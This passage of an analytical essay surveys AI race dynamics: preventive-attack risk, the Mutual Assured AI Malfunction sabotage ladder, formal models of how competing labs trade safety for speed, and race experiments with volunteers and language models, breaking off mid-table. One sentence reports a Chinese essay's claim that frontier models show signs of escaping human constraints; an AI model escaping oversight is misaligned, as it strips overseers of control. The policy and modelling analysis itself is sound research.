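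Leaders would also act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not Fearon was right. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter of the volume, thinks fast progress makes attack more likely for this reason. Washington and Moscow had decades to develop hotlines, treaties and a shared understanding of deterrence. In AI, competitors' relative positions can change within weeks, so a government might think it has very little time to act, and strike on incomplete information.

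RAND's main study of preventive attack, Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets out the variables that push states towards preventive war and applies them to the development of human-level AI. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Surprisingly, it finds an attack relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than when it wants to prevent one.

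The model above suggests why. A state that is falling behind would have to attack a stronger rival over a technology whose power nobody has yet seen. The leader already knows what the technology can do, and may expect its own AI to reduce what it would lose by attacking. If that is right, winning the race might not end the danger, because the winner would have a reason to stop everyone else from catching up.

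The newsletter Import AI inferred from the RAND paper that warning leaders about powerful AI could increase the risk of war, if believing in it makes them more willing to attack. But keeping them ignorant would leave them unprepared for everything else AI might do.

### Why racing invites attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a project that promises military dominance through superintelligence gives rivals a reason to stop it before it succeeds. They accept that superintelligence would give its first owner such dominance, but reject the conclusion some American writers draw from this, that the United States must get there first. If a Chinese superintelligence would be intolerable to the United States, they reason, an American one would be just as intolerable to China.

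Secrecy makes the problem worse. If spies can steal the project's work, rivals keep up and the lead disappears, but if they cannot, rivals may have to choose between submitting and attacking. Locking the whole project inside one secure site would protect it from theft but make it more vulnerable to missile attack.

Katzke and Futerman find three circumstances in which a state could race without a serious risk of war, and doubt that any of them would hold. Its rivals might not realise how much superintelligence matters, but then they would not be racing and there would be no need to beat them. The state might hide its progress, but the project would use so much electricity and equipment that it would be hard to conceal. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but that would require a very close race, which would remove the spare time that a leader is supposed to spend on safety.

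The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a decisive lead is both achievable and safe to pursue. It applies less to a race for ordinary economic and military advantage, which Katzke and Futerman deliberately leave out. China might also prefer to let the United States go first. Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy, in which Beijing copies American advances and expects to put them to better use. Under that strategy, an attack would interrupt research that China hoped to benefit from.

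### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under this arrangement, if any state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Since every state expects this, none has much to gain from trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the leading powers were already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt.

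The threats form an escalation ladder. A state begins by spying on a rival's project. If it sees something alarming, it can interfere covertly, for instance by having an insider corrupt a training run. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, followed by physical strikes on the buildings. The top rung is threats against targets unrelated to AI.

The arrangement is stable only if each state can see what its rivals are building, disable it in time and make clear which projects would provoke an attack. Rivals also have to understand the escalation ladder, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a general war. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore recommended clear communication, inspections and building data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people.

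The comparison with nuclear deterrence is only partly accurate. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to punish an attack that everybody can see, and the policy works if nobody ever carries out the threat. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, while the evidence is still uncertain, and its purpose is to prevent that success rather than punish the attempt. It resembles past efforts to stop countries from building nuclear weapons, such as the Stuxnet worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. States have repeatedly carried out such sabotage, which makes the threat more believable but also makes peace less secure.

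### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

Critics of the proposal doubt that a state could tell when a rival was close to superintelligence. A giant data centre is hard to hide, as Katzke and Futerman point out, but a satellite photograph does not show whether the computers inside are running AI for customers or using it to develop a more capable AI. Suppose one project in 20 is dangerous, and spies flag 90 per cent of the dangerous projects but also 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 200 projects, they would flag nine dangerous and 19 harmless ones. If a state attacked every flagged project, about two thirds of its targets would be harmless.

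Agreeing on a threshold is also difficult. One candidate is the point at which AI improves itself without human researchers, but developers have been automating their research gradually, so it may not be obvious when they cross it. Mueller notes that an opponent can safely go right up to any explicit red line. Vague threats may discourage an opponent from getting close, but they also make it easier to provoke an attack by accident.

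Even a well-timed attack might achieve little, because a developer can keep copies of its model in several places and spread its work over many data centres, and its researchers would remember what they had learned. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. AI could make them more effective. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on what states could achieve by hacking, and that AI will ease that shortage. But AI could also help defenders, so it is uncertain which side would gain more.

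The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. A country that is losing the race might be willing to sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy a better one. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for an opponent's queen (he also evaluated the proposal with two RAND colleagues in Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*). Threatening to destroy such a country's AI industry in return would therefore not deter it. The threatened punishment has to be worse, which makes a wider war more likely if deterrence fails. An attacker who expects to remain anonymous may not fear punishment at all.

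Following the advice to build data centres in remote places makes strikes on them less deadly, and therefore less likely to start a larger war, but also more tempting. Mueller points out that a state can discourage attacks by putting valuable sites near civilians, because an attacker then has to expect a harsher response.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage their rivals whether or not anyone adopts a doctrine, and that stabilising measures can turn this temptation into deterrence. They give a persuasive reason to prepare for sabotage, but they don't show that governments could agree on those measures or that the measures would work in a crisis.

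*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also finds the proposal compelling but rejects threats of preventive war in favour of restraint, mutual assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new weapons, so that it can avoid disaster whoever leads. Resilience conflicts directly with mutual malfunction, which requires each country's projects to remain vulnerable. If one side protected its data centres and the other could not, deterrence would work in only one direction. (The AI Futures Project's Plan A makes vulnerability part of a treaty, as told under "The case that many developers make the world safer".)

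### Could both sides hold back?

Whether restraint can last depends partly on what each side would gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does too. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state in this example does better by holding back if it sees more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same, so inspections that are far from perfect could still be good enough.

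The result depends on the low value of racing alone, which Katzke and Futerman justify by the risks of war, losing control of the AI and concentrating power at home. If leaders think winning alone is worth 12, they will race whatever the other side does. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which self-interest leaves everyone worse off. RAND has modelled the race as a choice between speeding up and holding back that depends on how leaders weigh the advantage of being first against the dangers. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation when the model includes them.

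A state may still build a dangerous AI if it doubts its rival's restraint. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. Inspections that brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

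Arms inspections often fail because they reveal too much. An inspector who can confirm that a base has no forbidden weapons may also learn which other weapons are there. Katzke and Futerman think arms control would be easier for superintelligence than for AI in general, because a project to build superintelligence would be separate from the civilian economy. That separation looks doubtful in 2026, when the companies developing the most advanced AI also sell their models to the public. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

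### Relations in 2026

American politicians often describe a race already under way. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such language raises the risk of attack, because it gives Beijing reason to think Washington expects the winner to dominate. Rendall and colleagues find much less public evidence that China is racing. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips, for example by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, which is odd if the United States believes its survival depends on staying ahead.

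Diplomacy has produced mixed results. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the President had turned down joint safety work despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. Trump also announced a voluntary accord on AI signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies. Summits lower the risk somewhat because they let the two leaders explain their intentions before a crisis. But a domestic accord gives China no way to check on American developers, and refusing joint work removes one of the easier ways to build trust. Rendall and colleagues argue that shared safety research could succeed even if arms control failed, and would make it more likely that whoever built superintelligence first knew how to align it.

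The United States tightened its chip controls again in November. A Commerce Department rule released on the 16th covers Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, the Center for a New American Security noted. Suppliers now need licences for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, one of China's leading developers, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost remote access entirely.

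The rule probably raises the risk of conflict, though it may reduce American fears of being overtaken. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the frontier, so China can expect to catch up without force. A wider gap would weaken that expectation and make theft more attractive. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the fewer of them China can use, the less it would lose if a war stopped production. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would add to tensions over the island and make a crisis there more likely to lead to war.

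Chinese official writing has begun to treat superintelligence as a serious danger. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. This could affect the danger of war in either direction. Taking superintelligence seriously makes a preventive attack more likely, because it gives leaders a reason to bomb a data centre. But leaders who think nobody could control superintelligence also have less reason to want to build it first, and more reason to accept limits that bind both countries.

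## Does each added competitor reduce safety?

Most multipolar scenarios assume that a developer with more rivals will be less careful. If so, every new lab adds to the danger. Economists and philosophers have examined this assumption with formal models in which each competitor chooses how fast or how safely to work, based on its own interests and what the others do. In most of the models, two competitors are more dangerous than one, but the effect of adding a third or a tenth differs between models. The models also cover only accidents, so a monopolist using a perfectly obedient AI to seize power would count as a safe outcome.

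### Why a close second makes the leader careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.3, its AI has a 30 per cent chance of working and a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

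Each team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities and enmity is 1. The best team has a capability of 0.8 and the second 0.5, a lead of 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.3. The second team can beat that with a safety level just under 0.2, which gives it almost a 20 per cent chance of a working AI instead of none. So the leader has to take more risk. At a safety level of 0.3 its score is 0.5, and the second team has no reason to try to match that, because it would have to drop every precaution and make a disaster certain.

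In general, to overtake a leader with safety s and lead d, the second team must go below s − d. Winning that way is worth at most s − d to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. It stays put as long as:

s − d ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses the smaller of 1 and d/e.

To find the average risk, let enmity be 1 and let capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If n teams land at random on a line of length 1, they divide it into n + 1 gaps with the same average length. The expected gap between the top two is therefore 1/(n + 1), and so is the leader's expected safety. The risk of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams, 75 per cent with three and 83 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues give a general formula for the case where μ is no larger than e, and it yields the same figures:

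risk = 1 − μ / [e(n + 1)]

Extra teams raise the risk because the runner-up is likely to be closer behind the leader when more teams compete. Most of the increase comes from the first few added teams. The third team adds eight percentage points to the risk, while the tenth adds less than one.

These figures describe an extreme race, in which teams hate a rival's success as much as a disaster, and dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the full gap in capability between the strongest and weakest competitors. The results change if enmity is 0.5 and μ is 4, a value that makes skill matter much more than risk-taking. They also depend on what the teams know.

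If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly improves a team's odds and hurts the team only if it wins, which becomes less likely as the field grows. Each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en) or 1, whichever is lower, so adding teams makes no difference until n exceeds μ/e. In the milder race, up to eight teams take every precaution, and adding a ninth creates an 11 per cent risk.

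If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble and strong ones have no need to. Extra teams can then make the race safer, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. Applying the formulas to both races gives these risks of disaster, in per cent:

| What each team knows | Extreme race, 2 teams | Extreme race, 5 teams | Milder race, 2 teams | Milder race, 3 teams | Milder race, 5 teams |
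|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its own | 67 | 83 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Everyone's | 67 | 83 | 12 | 17 | 27 |

When knowledge is private, a third team lowers the risk in the milder race, but adding two more raises it again. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8. The exception is narrow and applies where the risk is already low.

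### When careless firms get copied

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, after working out what everyone else will do. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) assume less foresight in *To regulate or not*, where firms race over many rounds and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Some firms always develop safely, some never do, and others start safely and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

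An unsafe firm avoids the cost of precautions and moves m times as fast, but with probability p it has a setback and loses everything it has earned. In each round the firms share the revenue from their current products, and the first to finish wins a large prize.

If the prize is close, it is worth far more per round than current sales. Suppose unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but have a 60 per cent risk of a setback, and measure payoffs in units of the prize per round. Two safe firms expect 0.5 each. An unsafe firm racing a safe one wins the race and expects 0.4 × 1.5, or 0.6, while the safe firm gets almost nothing. Two unsafe firms expect 0.3 each. Each firm does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 0.3 instead of 0.5.

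The firms do better as a group by being safe whenever p is above 1 − 1/m, which is 33 per cent here. But with two competitors, safe behaviour spreads by copying only if p is above 1 − 1/(3m), or 78 per cent. Between those two thresholds, unsafe behaviour spreads even though it makes the firms worse off. With five competitors, the upper threshold rises to 94 per cent while the lower one stays at 33 per cent. Adding firms widens the range because a single unsafe firm is enough to take the prize from all the others.

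When p is below 33 per cent, careless firms earn more even as a group, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could then reduce welfare. But they measure welfare by the developers' own payoffs. A firm that stands to win the prize might accept a 30 per cent chance of disaster even if people who live near its customers would not.

The result changes if the prize is a long way off. Han and colleagues illustrate this with a race of a million rounds, in which the prize is worth 0.01 per round, total sales bring in 4 and precautions cost each firm 1. A firm that cuts corners gains an advantage for only one round, because conditionally safe rivals then cut corners too. If nobody inspects the firms, carelessness spreads at the expense of conditional safety only when p is below the cost of precautions divided by total sales, here 25 per cent. That threshold doesn't depend on the number of firms.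 More competitors do make precautions harder to afford, because each firm pays the full cost out of a smaller share of sales, and with four firms precautions would use up all the revenue.

### Could a third rival help?

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, the economist Mattias Polborn (2025) finds that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more reduces recklessness. In his model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown limit it destroys everyone.

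The risk depends only on the loosest player. Anyone more cautious than that gives up some chance of winning without making the world safer, so they all settle on the same level. At that level, each player's incentive to loosen a little more is:

a v (n − 1) / [n(n + v)]

Here n is the number of players, and v is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, which is set at 1. The term a measures how strongly a more powerful technology improves the odds of winning. A level of recklessness can last only if loosening a player's restrictions by 1 per cent lowers the chance of survival by a percentage at least as large as this incentive.

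If a is 1 and the benefit of winning is half as large as the harm from a catastrophe, the incentive is 0.100 with two players, 0.095 with three and 0.073 with five. When there are many players, a small improvement rarely decides who wins, but a catastrophe harms each player nearly as much as it would with fewer players.

Polborn states the result in general terms, but it depends on how much winning is worth relative to the harm from a catastrophe. If winning is worth four times that harm, the incentive rises from 0.33 with two players to 0.38 with three, then falls to 0.36 with five. A third player makes things worse whenever winning is worth more than avoiding the catastrophe. Few people would value winning above survival, so Polborn's result is plausible if the catastrophe is extinction. But he also applies the model to milder disasters, such as the sudden loss of most traditional jobs,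 and a company might well accept a good chance of that in return for dominating its market.

Another difficulty is that the equilibrium depends on whichever player values winning most, and any newcomer might be that player. If two developers have a v of 0.2 and a third arrives with a v of 1, the incentive rises from 0.045 to 0.167. The reassuring result therefore applies to similar competitors, not to a field that grows by attracting more reckless people.

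A year later, Polborn and two colleagues built a model in which additional competitors do raise the risk (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn 2026, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*). Firms in this model divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when more firms share the same total, more of it goes to speed. In the 2025 model, by contrast, the only thing firms give up by taking precautions is power.

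Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). This could be why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety reverses at the critical number of competitors. In a small market, extra computing power may let a firm spend more on both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, which is nearly the opposite of restricting every firm's access to chips. The team also sees merit in a publicly funded project that puts safety first, because private firms might respond by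 slowing down. In that case, the added competitor would reduce the risk because it would not be trying to win in the same way.

### Three labs and a common rule

The most detailed estimate comes from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. The paper models a takeoff that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. They use 5 per cent for safety and the rest to serve customers. Their computing power doubles every six months whatever they choose.

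Danger comes from using a powerful model and from training a stronger one that nobody yet understands. Safety research reduces both dangers by about 8 per cent a month. A lab that slows down therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it is also exposed to the dangers of that level for longer.

A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as that business. A lab with a year's lead over two level rivals wins the prize 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

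Gan asks how much safer an extra month of delay must make the world before a lab will accept it. For one of n racing labs, the required cut in cumulative hazard is:

nr + κ(n − 1)π

The first part is the monthly discount rate, r (0.25 per cent), multiplied by the number of labs, because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it creates. The second part comes from the contest and combines κ, the advantage of arriving a month earlier (7.5 per cent), with π, the prize's share of the industry's final value (one half). For three labs, the two parts are 0.75 and 7.5 per cent, which total about 8.3 per cent.

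If a rule set one pace for all three labs, a cut of only 0.25 per cent would be enough to justify another month, because no lab would gain on the others by arriving earlier and the pace would reflect all of the hazard.

Racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the best common rule, they use 0.06 per cent, take 69 months and have a 5.8 per cent chance. If the rule also made every lab devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the chance would fall to 4.1 per cent. Without a limit on speed, the same safety requirement would leave the chance at 53.6 per cent, because the labs would race harder. This is one reason to doubt that audits alone, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026, would slow the labs down.

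Research would continue even at a 0.06 per cent share of computing power, because total computing power would grow almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. By the end, that share would exceed everything the labs had at the start. Gan assumes this growth, but investors seem unlikely to keep paying for it through nearly six years of slow progress. A rule that delayed the end of takeoff by at most a year may be more realistic, and it would leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

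More labs make the race faster. Two labs spend 11 per cent on research and take about 28 months, with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. Four labs spend the maximum of 95 per cent and finish in under 15 months, with an 81 per cent chance. Adding a fifth lab makes no difference because four already spend the maximum.

In these figures the total hazard depends on the labs' pace, not their number. Gan also tries a version in which each lab adds its own hazard. Competitive pressure then peaks at three labs and eases slightly as the prize becomes a smaller share of the industry's value, but total risk still rises with every lab from the first to the fifth. Extra firms are harmful both when each new lab has its own computers, as in Gan's model, and when labs divide a fixed pool, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

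It takes both the contest and the shared hazard to produce such a fast race. Without a prize for speed, the three labs would spend 0.33 per cent on research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 per cent. If they still competed for the prize but each took into account all the hazard from its own research, they would spend 3.1 per cent, and the chance would be 33 per cent.

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, both causes would disappear. All labs would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each lab's research would also make every lab's models more dangerous, so each lab would take the full hazard into account and slow to the pace of the common rule.

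This supports the idea, also found in Plan A, that open research could weaken a race, but only if labs publish all their research without delay. Otherwise, some labs would regain a head start. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, could also read the findings.

A lab achieves much less by adopting the slow pace alone. If one of the three does so, the others reduce their research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm that convincingly commits to caution. Gan agrees that rivals may slow down in response, but finds that they can also speed up if the prize is small compared with their ordinary business.

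### Where Gan's numbers break down

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so they are not findings. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model's contribution is to compare that race with what happens under other rules or with other numbers of labs.

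This method fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest makes labs settle on half. Each month of a short takeoff is so dangerous that hurrying avoids a lot of exposure, which makes delay less valuable. When Gan keeps the original strength of contest, the labs go straight to the 95 per cent limit, and a takeoff that would have lasted nine months ends in seven, with a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe.

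The fit also fails if safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, or if an unrestrained race has less than about a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe. At such a low risk, labs would spend more than half on research even without the prize. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, below that threshold, although the risk in an all-out race should be higher than in the average future those researchers had in mind. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the method still works and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

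### Holding back while a rival decides

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a pace and keeps to it. Real labs can wait, watch and change their minds. Two recent models allow for this, with just two competitors, and give very different results on whether the prospect of a shared catastrophe would deter anyone.

In Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the firm that deploys AGI first pays a cost I. With probability q the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the second firm gets a share S. Otherwise both firms suffer a loss of D. Their expected payoffs are:

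first: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

second: SqV − (1 − q)D

A firm deploys when going first is worth more than coming second. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so the size of the disaster does not affect the decision.

Suppose I is 10, q is 90 per cent, D is 1,000, and the firm that comes second gains nothing. If the AGI is worth 50, going first has an expected value of −65 and coming second −100, so the firm deploys even though it expects a loss. It would deploy if the AGI were worth more than about 11, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 122. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper limit to 233 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

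Fear can even speed up the race if a firm thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it believes the rival's AGI has only an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the payoff from coming second is now −200. The firm would then rather deploy an AGI of its own that brings it no benefit, for a payoff of −110.

The weak point is that the payoff for coming second assumes the rival will deploy. If both firms could hold back, waiting would be worth 0, and a loss of 65 would be a strong reason to wait. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model of the choice before the race begins allows stable cooperation when the catastrophe is bad enough. His argument concerns firms that already expect their rival to go ahead.

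In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the two firms can observe each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, g, expressed as a fraction of the firms' top speed. AI poses no danger while it stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once the leading firm goes beyond that, a disaster may end both firms' profits. In the simplest case, the disaster arrives at a constant rate, λ.

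A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. Racing adds 1 − g more capability in each period than keeping to the safe pace. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms gain by racing and they cannot sustain a safe pace. If λ is above (1 − g)α, a leader does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will, so permanent racing breaks down.

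Between those limits, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. The firms may race because each expects the other to, or they may keep to the safe pace because each knows that exceeding it would start a race.

When α is 2, β is 1 and λ is 0.3, firms race if safety knowledge advances at half their top speed. At 80 per cent of top speed they could either race or settle at the safe pace, and at 90 per cent only the safe pace can last. Investment in safety research could therefore change how firms compete as well as how dangerous their products are.

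Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead before its rival can respond, and the lead grows with the delay between building a model and deploying it. If the safe pace is 80 per cent of top speed and the delay is ten months, the firm gains two months of full-speed work. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay does not exceed a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who report on unreleased models could let rivals respond sooner.

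### Which assumptions decide the answer

A winner-take-all prize raises the risk in almost every model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds profit-sharing to the race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Suppose the winner must give half the prize to good causes, and the firms dislike this 40 per cent as much as they dislike a disaster. In the extreme race with full information, this has the same effect as cutting enmity from 1 to 0.625. The risk falls from 67 to 49 per cent with two teams and from 83 to 73 per cent with five, so the larger field is still more dangerous.

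In Tan's example, the second firm would have to receive about 48 per cent of the prize for the suicide region to disappear. Gan finds that with three labs, making the contest half as decisive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent.

Whether a firm can prevent harm by holding back matters more than whether the harm is private or shared. In Polborn's model, a catastrophe would hurt every player, but the prospect of it still restrains them because a player who goes further than the rest creates the extra risk. In Tan's model, a shared loss restrains nobody because the rival will create the risk anyway. In the race that Han and colleagues describe, when the prize is close, the outcome is the same whether a setback hits only the careless firm or also its careful rival, because the careful firm has already lost.

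Extra competitors make it less likely that one firm's restraint will prevent anything. Suppose that in Tan's first example each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back if the firm does. Deploying first has an expected value of −65, while waiting has an expected value of −10 with one rival, −41 with five and −65 with ten. With more than ten rivals, the firm does better to deploy. This is probably the strongest argument that the number of competitors matters in itself, and it applies even if every competitor is fairly responsible.

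The models seem to conflict on whether firms should see one another's progress. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is safest, while Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy undermines restraint. The results differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, so a leader who learns that a rival is close can only use the news to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that choose repeatedly can respond if a rival speeds up, and the prospect of a response may deter the rival from doing so. AI companies revise their plans all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better, but its result covers only two firms. With ten firms, each would have nine rivals to watch, and any one of the ten could end the restraint.

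Hardly any of these models allow for customers who prefer a safer product. Gan leaves sales out of the labs' goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect unreliable AI to lose money, and if they are right, the models overstate the pressure to neglect safety. Han and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of customer choice, since in their race nobody uses a product once its maker's carelessness is exposed.

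The effect of exposure depends on how near the prize is. In a model of a long race between two firms, a 70 per cent chance of exposure in each round makes safety more profitable for the pair unless the risk of a setback is below 2 per cent. When the prize is close, exposure has almost no effect, because a firm that expects to win the whole market soon has little reason to worry about losing this year's customers.

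## Do competitors cut corners in practice?

Formal models can show when a developer with rivals has a reason to neglect safety, but not whether real people act on that reason. Researchers have begun to test this by putting volunteers, and later language models, into a simplified AI race. The conduct of AI companies is also evidence, since they have published safety rules and revised them while competing with one another.

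### Volunteers in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the race that Han and colleagues had modelled into an online game for two players. Each player ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately. If both players chose safe development, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

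Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had made unsafe choices half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and a taste for gambling to affect how safely people played. The results supported neither prediction. The 241 participants chose unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both groups, and the gamble each had picked beforehand did not predict how they raced. The researchers later added the 10 per cent group, bringing the total to 338, and its members chose unsafe 64 per cent of the time. But 69 per cent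 of that group were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group, and the difference in unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for nationality, age and sex.

The scoring may help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who are always safe get 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect about 7 each. But a player who is unsafe just once against an always-safe rival wins by half a step, runs only a 10 per cent risk and can expect 99 points. The game therefore rewards being slightly less careful than the other player, even when always being unsafe scores badly.

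After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose unsafe after their rival had. If a player who had just been safe would have a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe next when the rival had also been safe, the chance would be about 65 per cent when the rival had been unsafe. In a different analysis, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, it would be only 57 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from reckless players happening to meet.

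The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose the unsafe option, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Among players who had just been unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was the reverse, with those further ahead more likely to be unsafe again. Unsafe choices put players ahead, so it is hard to tell whether these players were responding to their lead or repeating a habit.

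Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these results are exploratory and do not establish cause. The results justify another experiment in which researchers predict imitation in advance, but they are not yet strong evidence about AI companies. The setback in the experiment harmed only the winner, whereas a disaster at an AI lab could harm millions of people. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how carelessly the same people would have played alone.

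### Language models in the same race

A team that included both researchers then had language models play the game, each against copies of itself (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). The table gives the percentage of unsafe choices in two-company races for people (from the second round on) and for five of the models, with the most reckless overall at the top.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
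|---|---|---|---|
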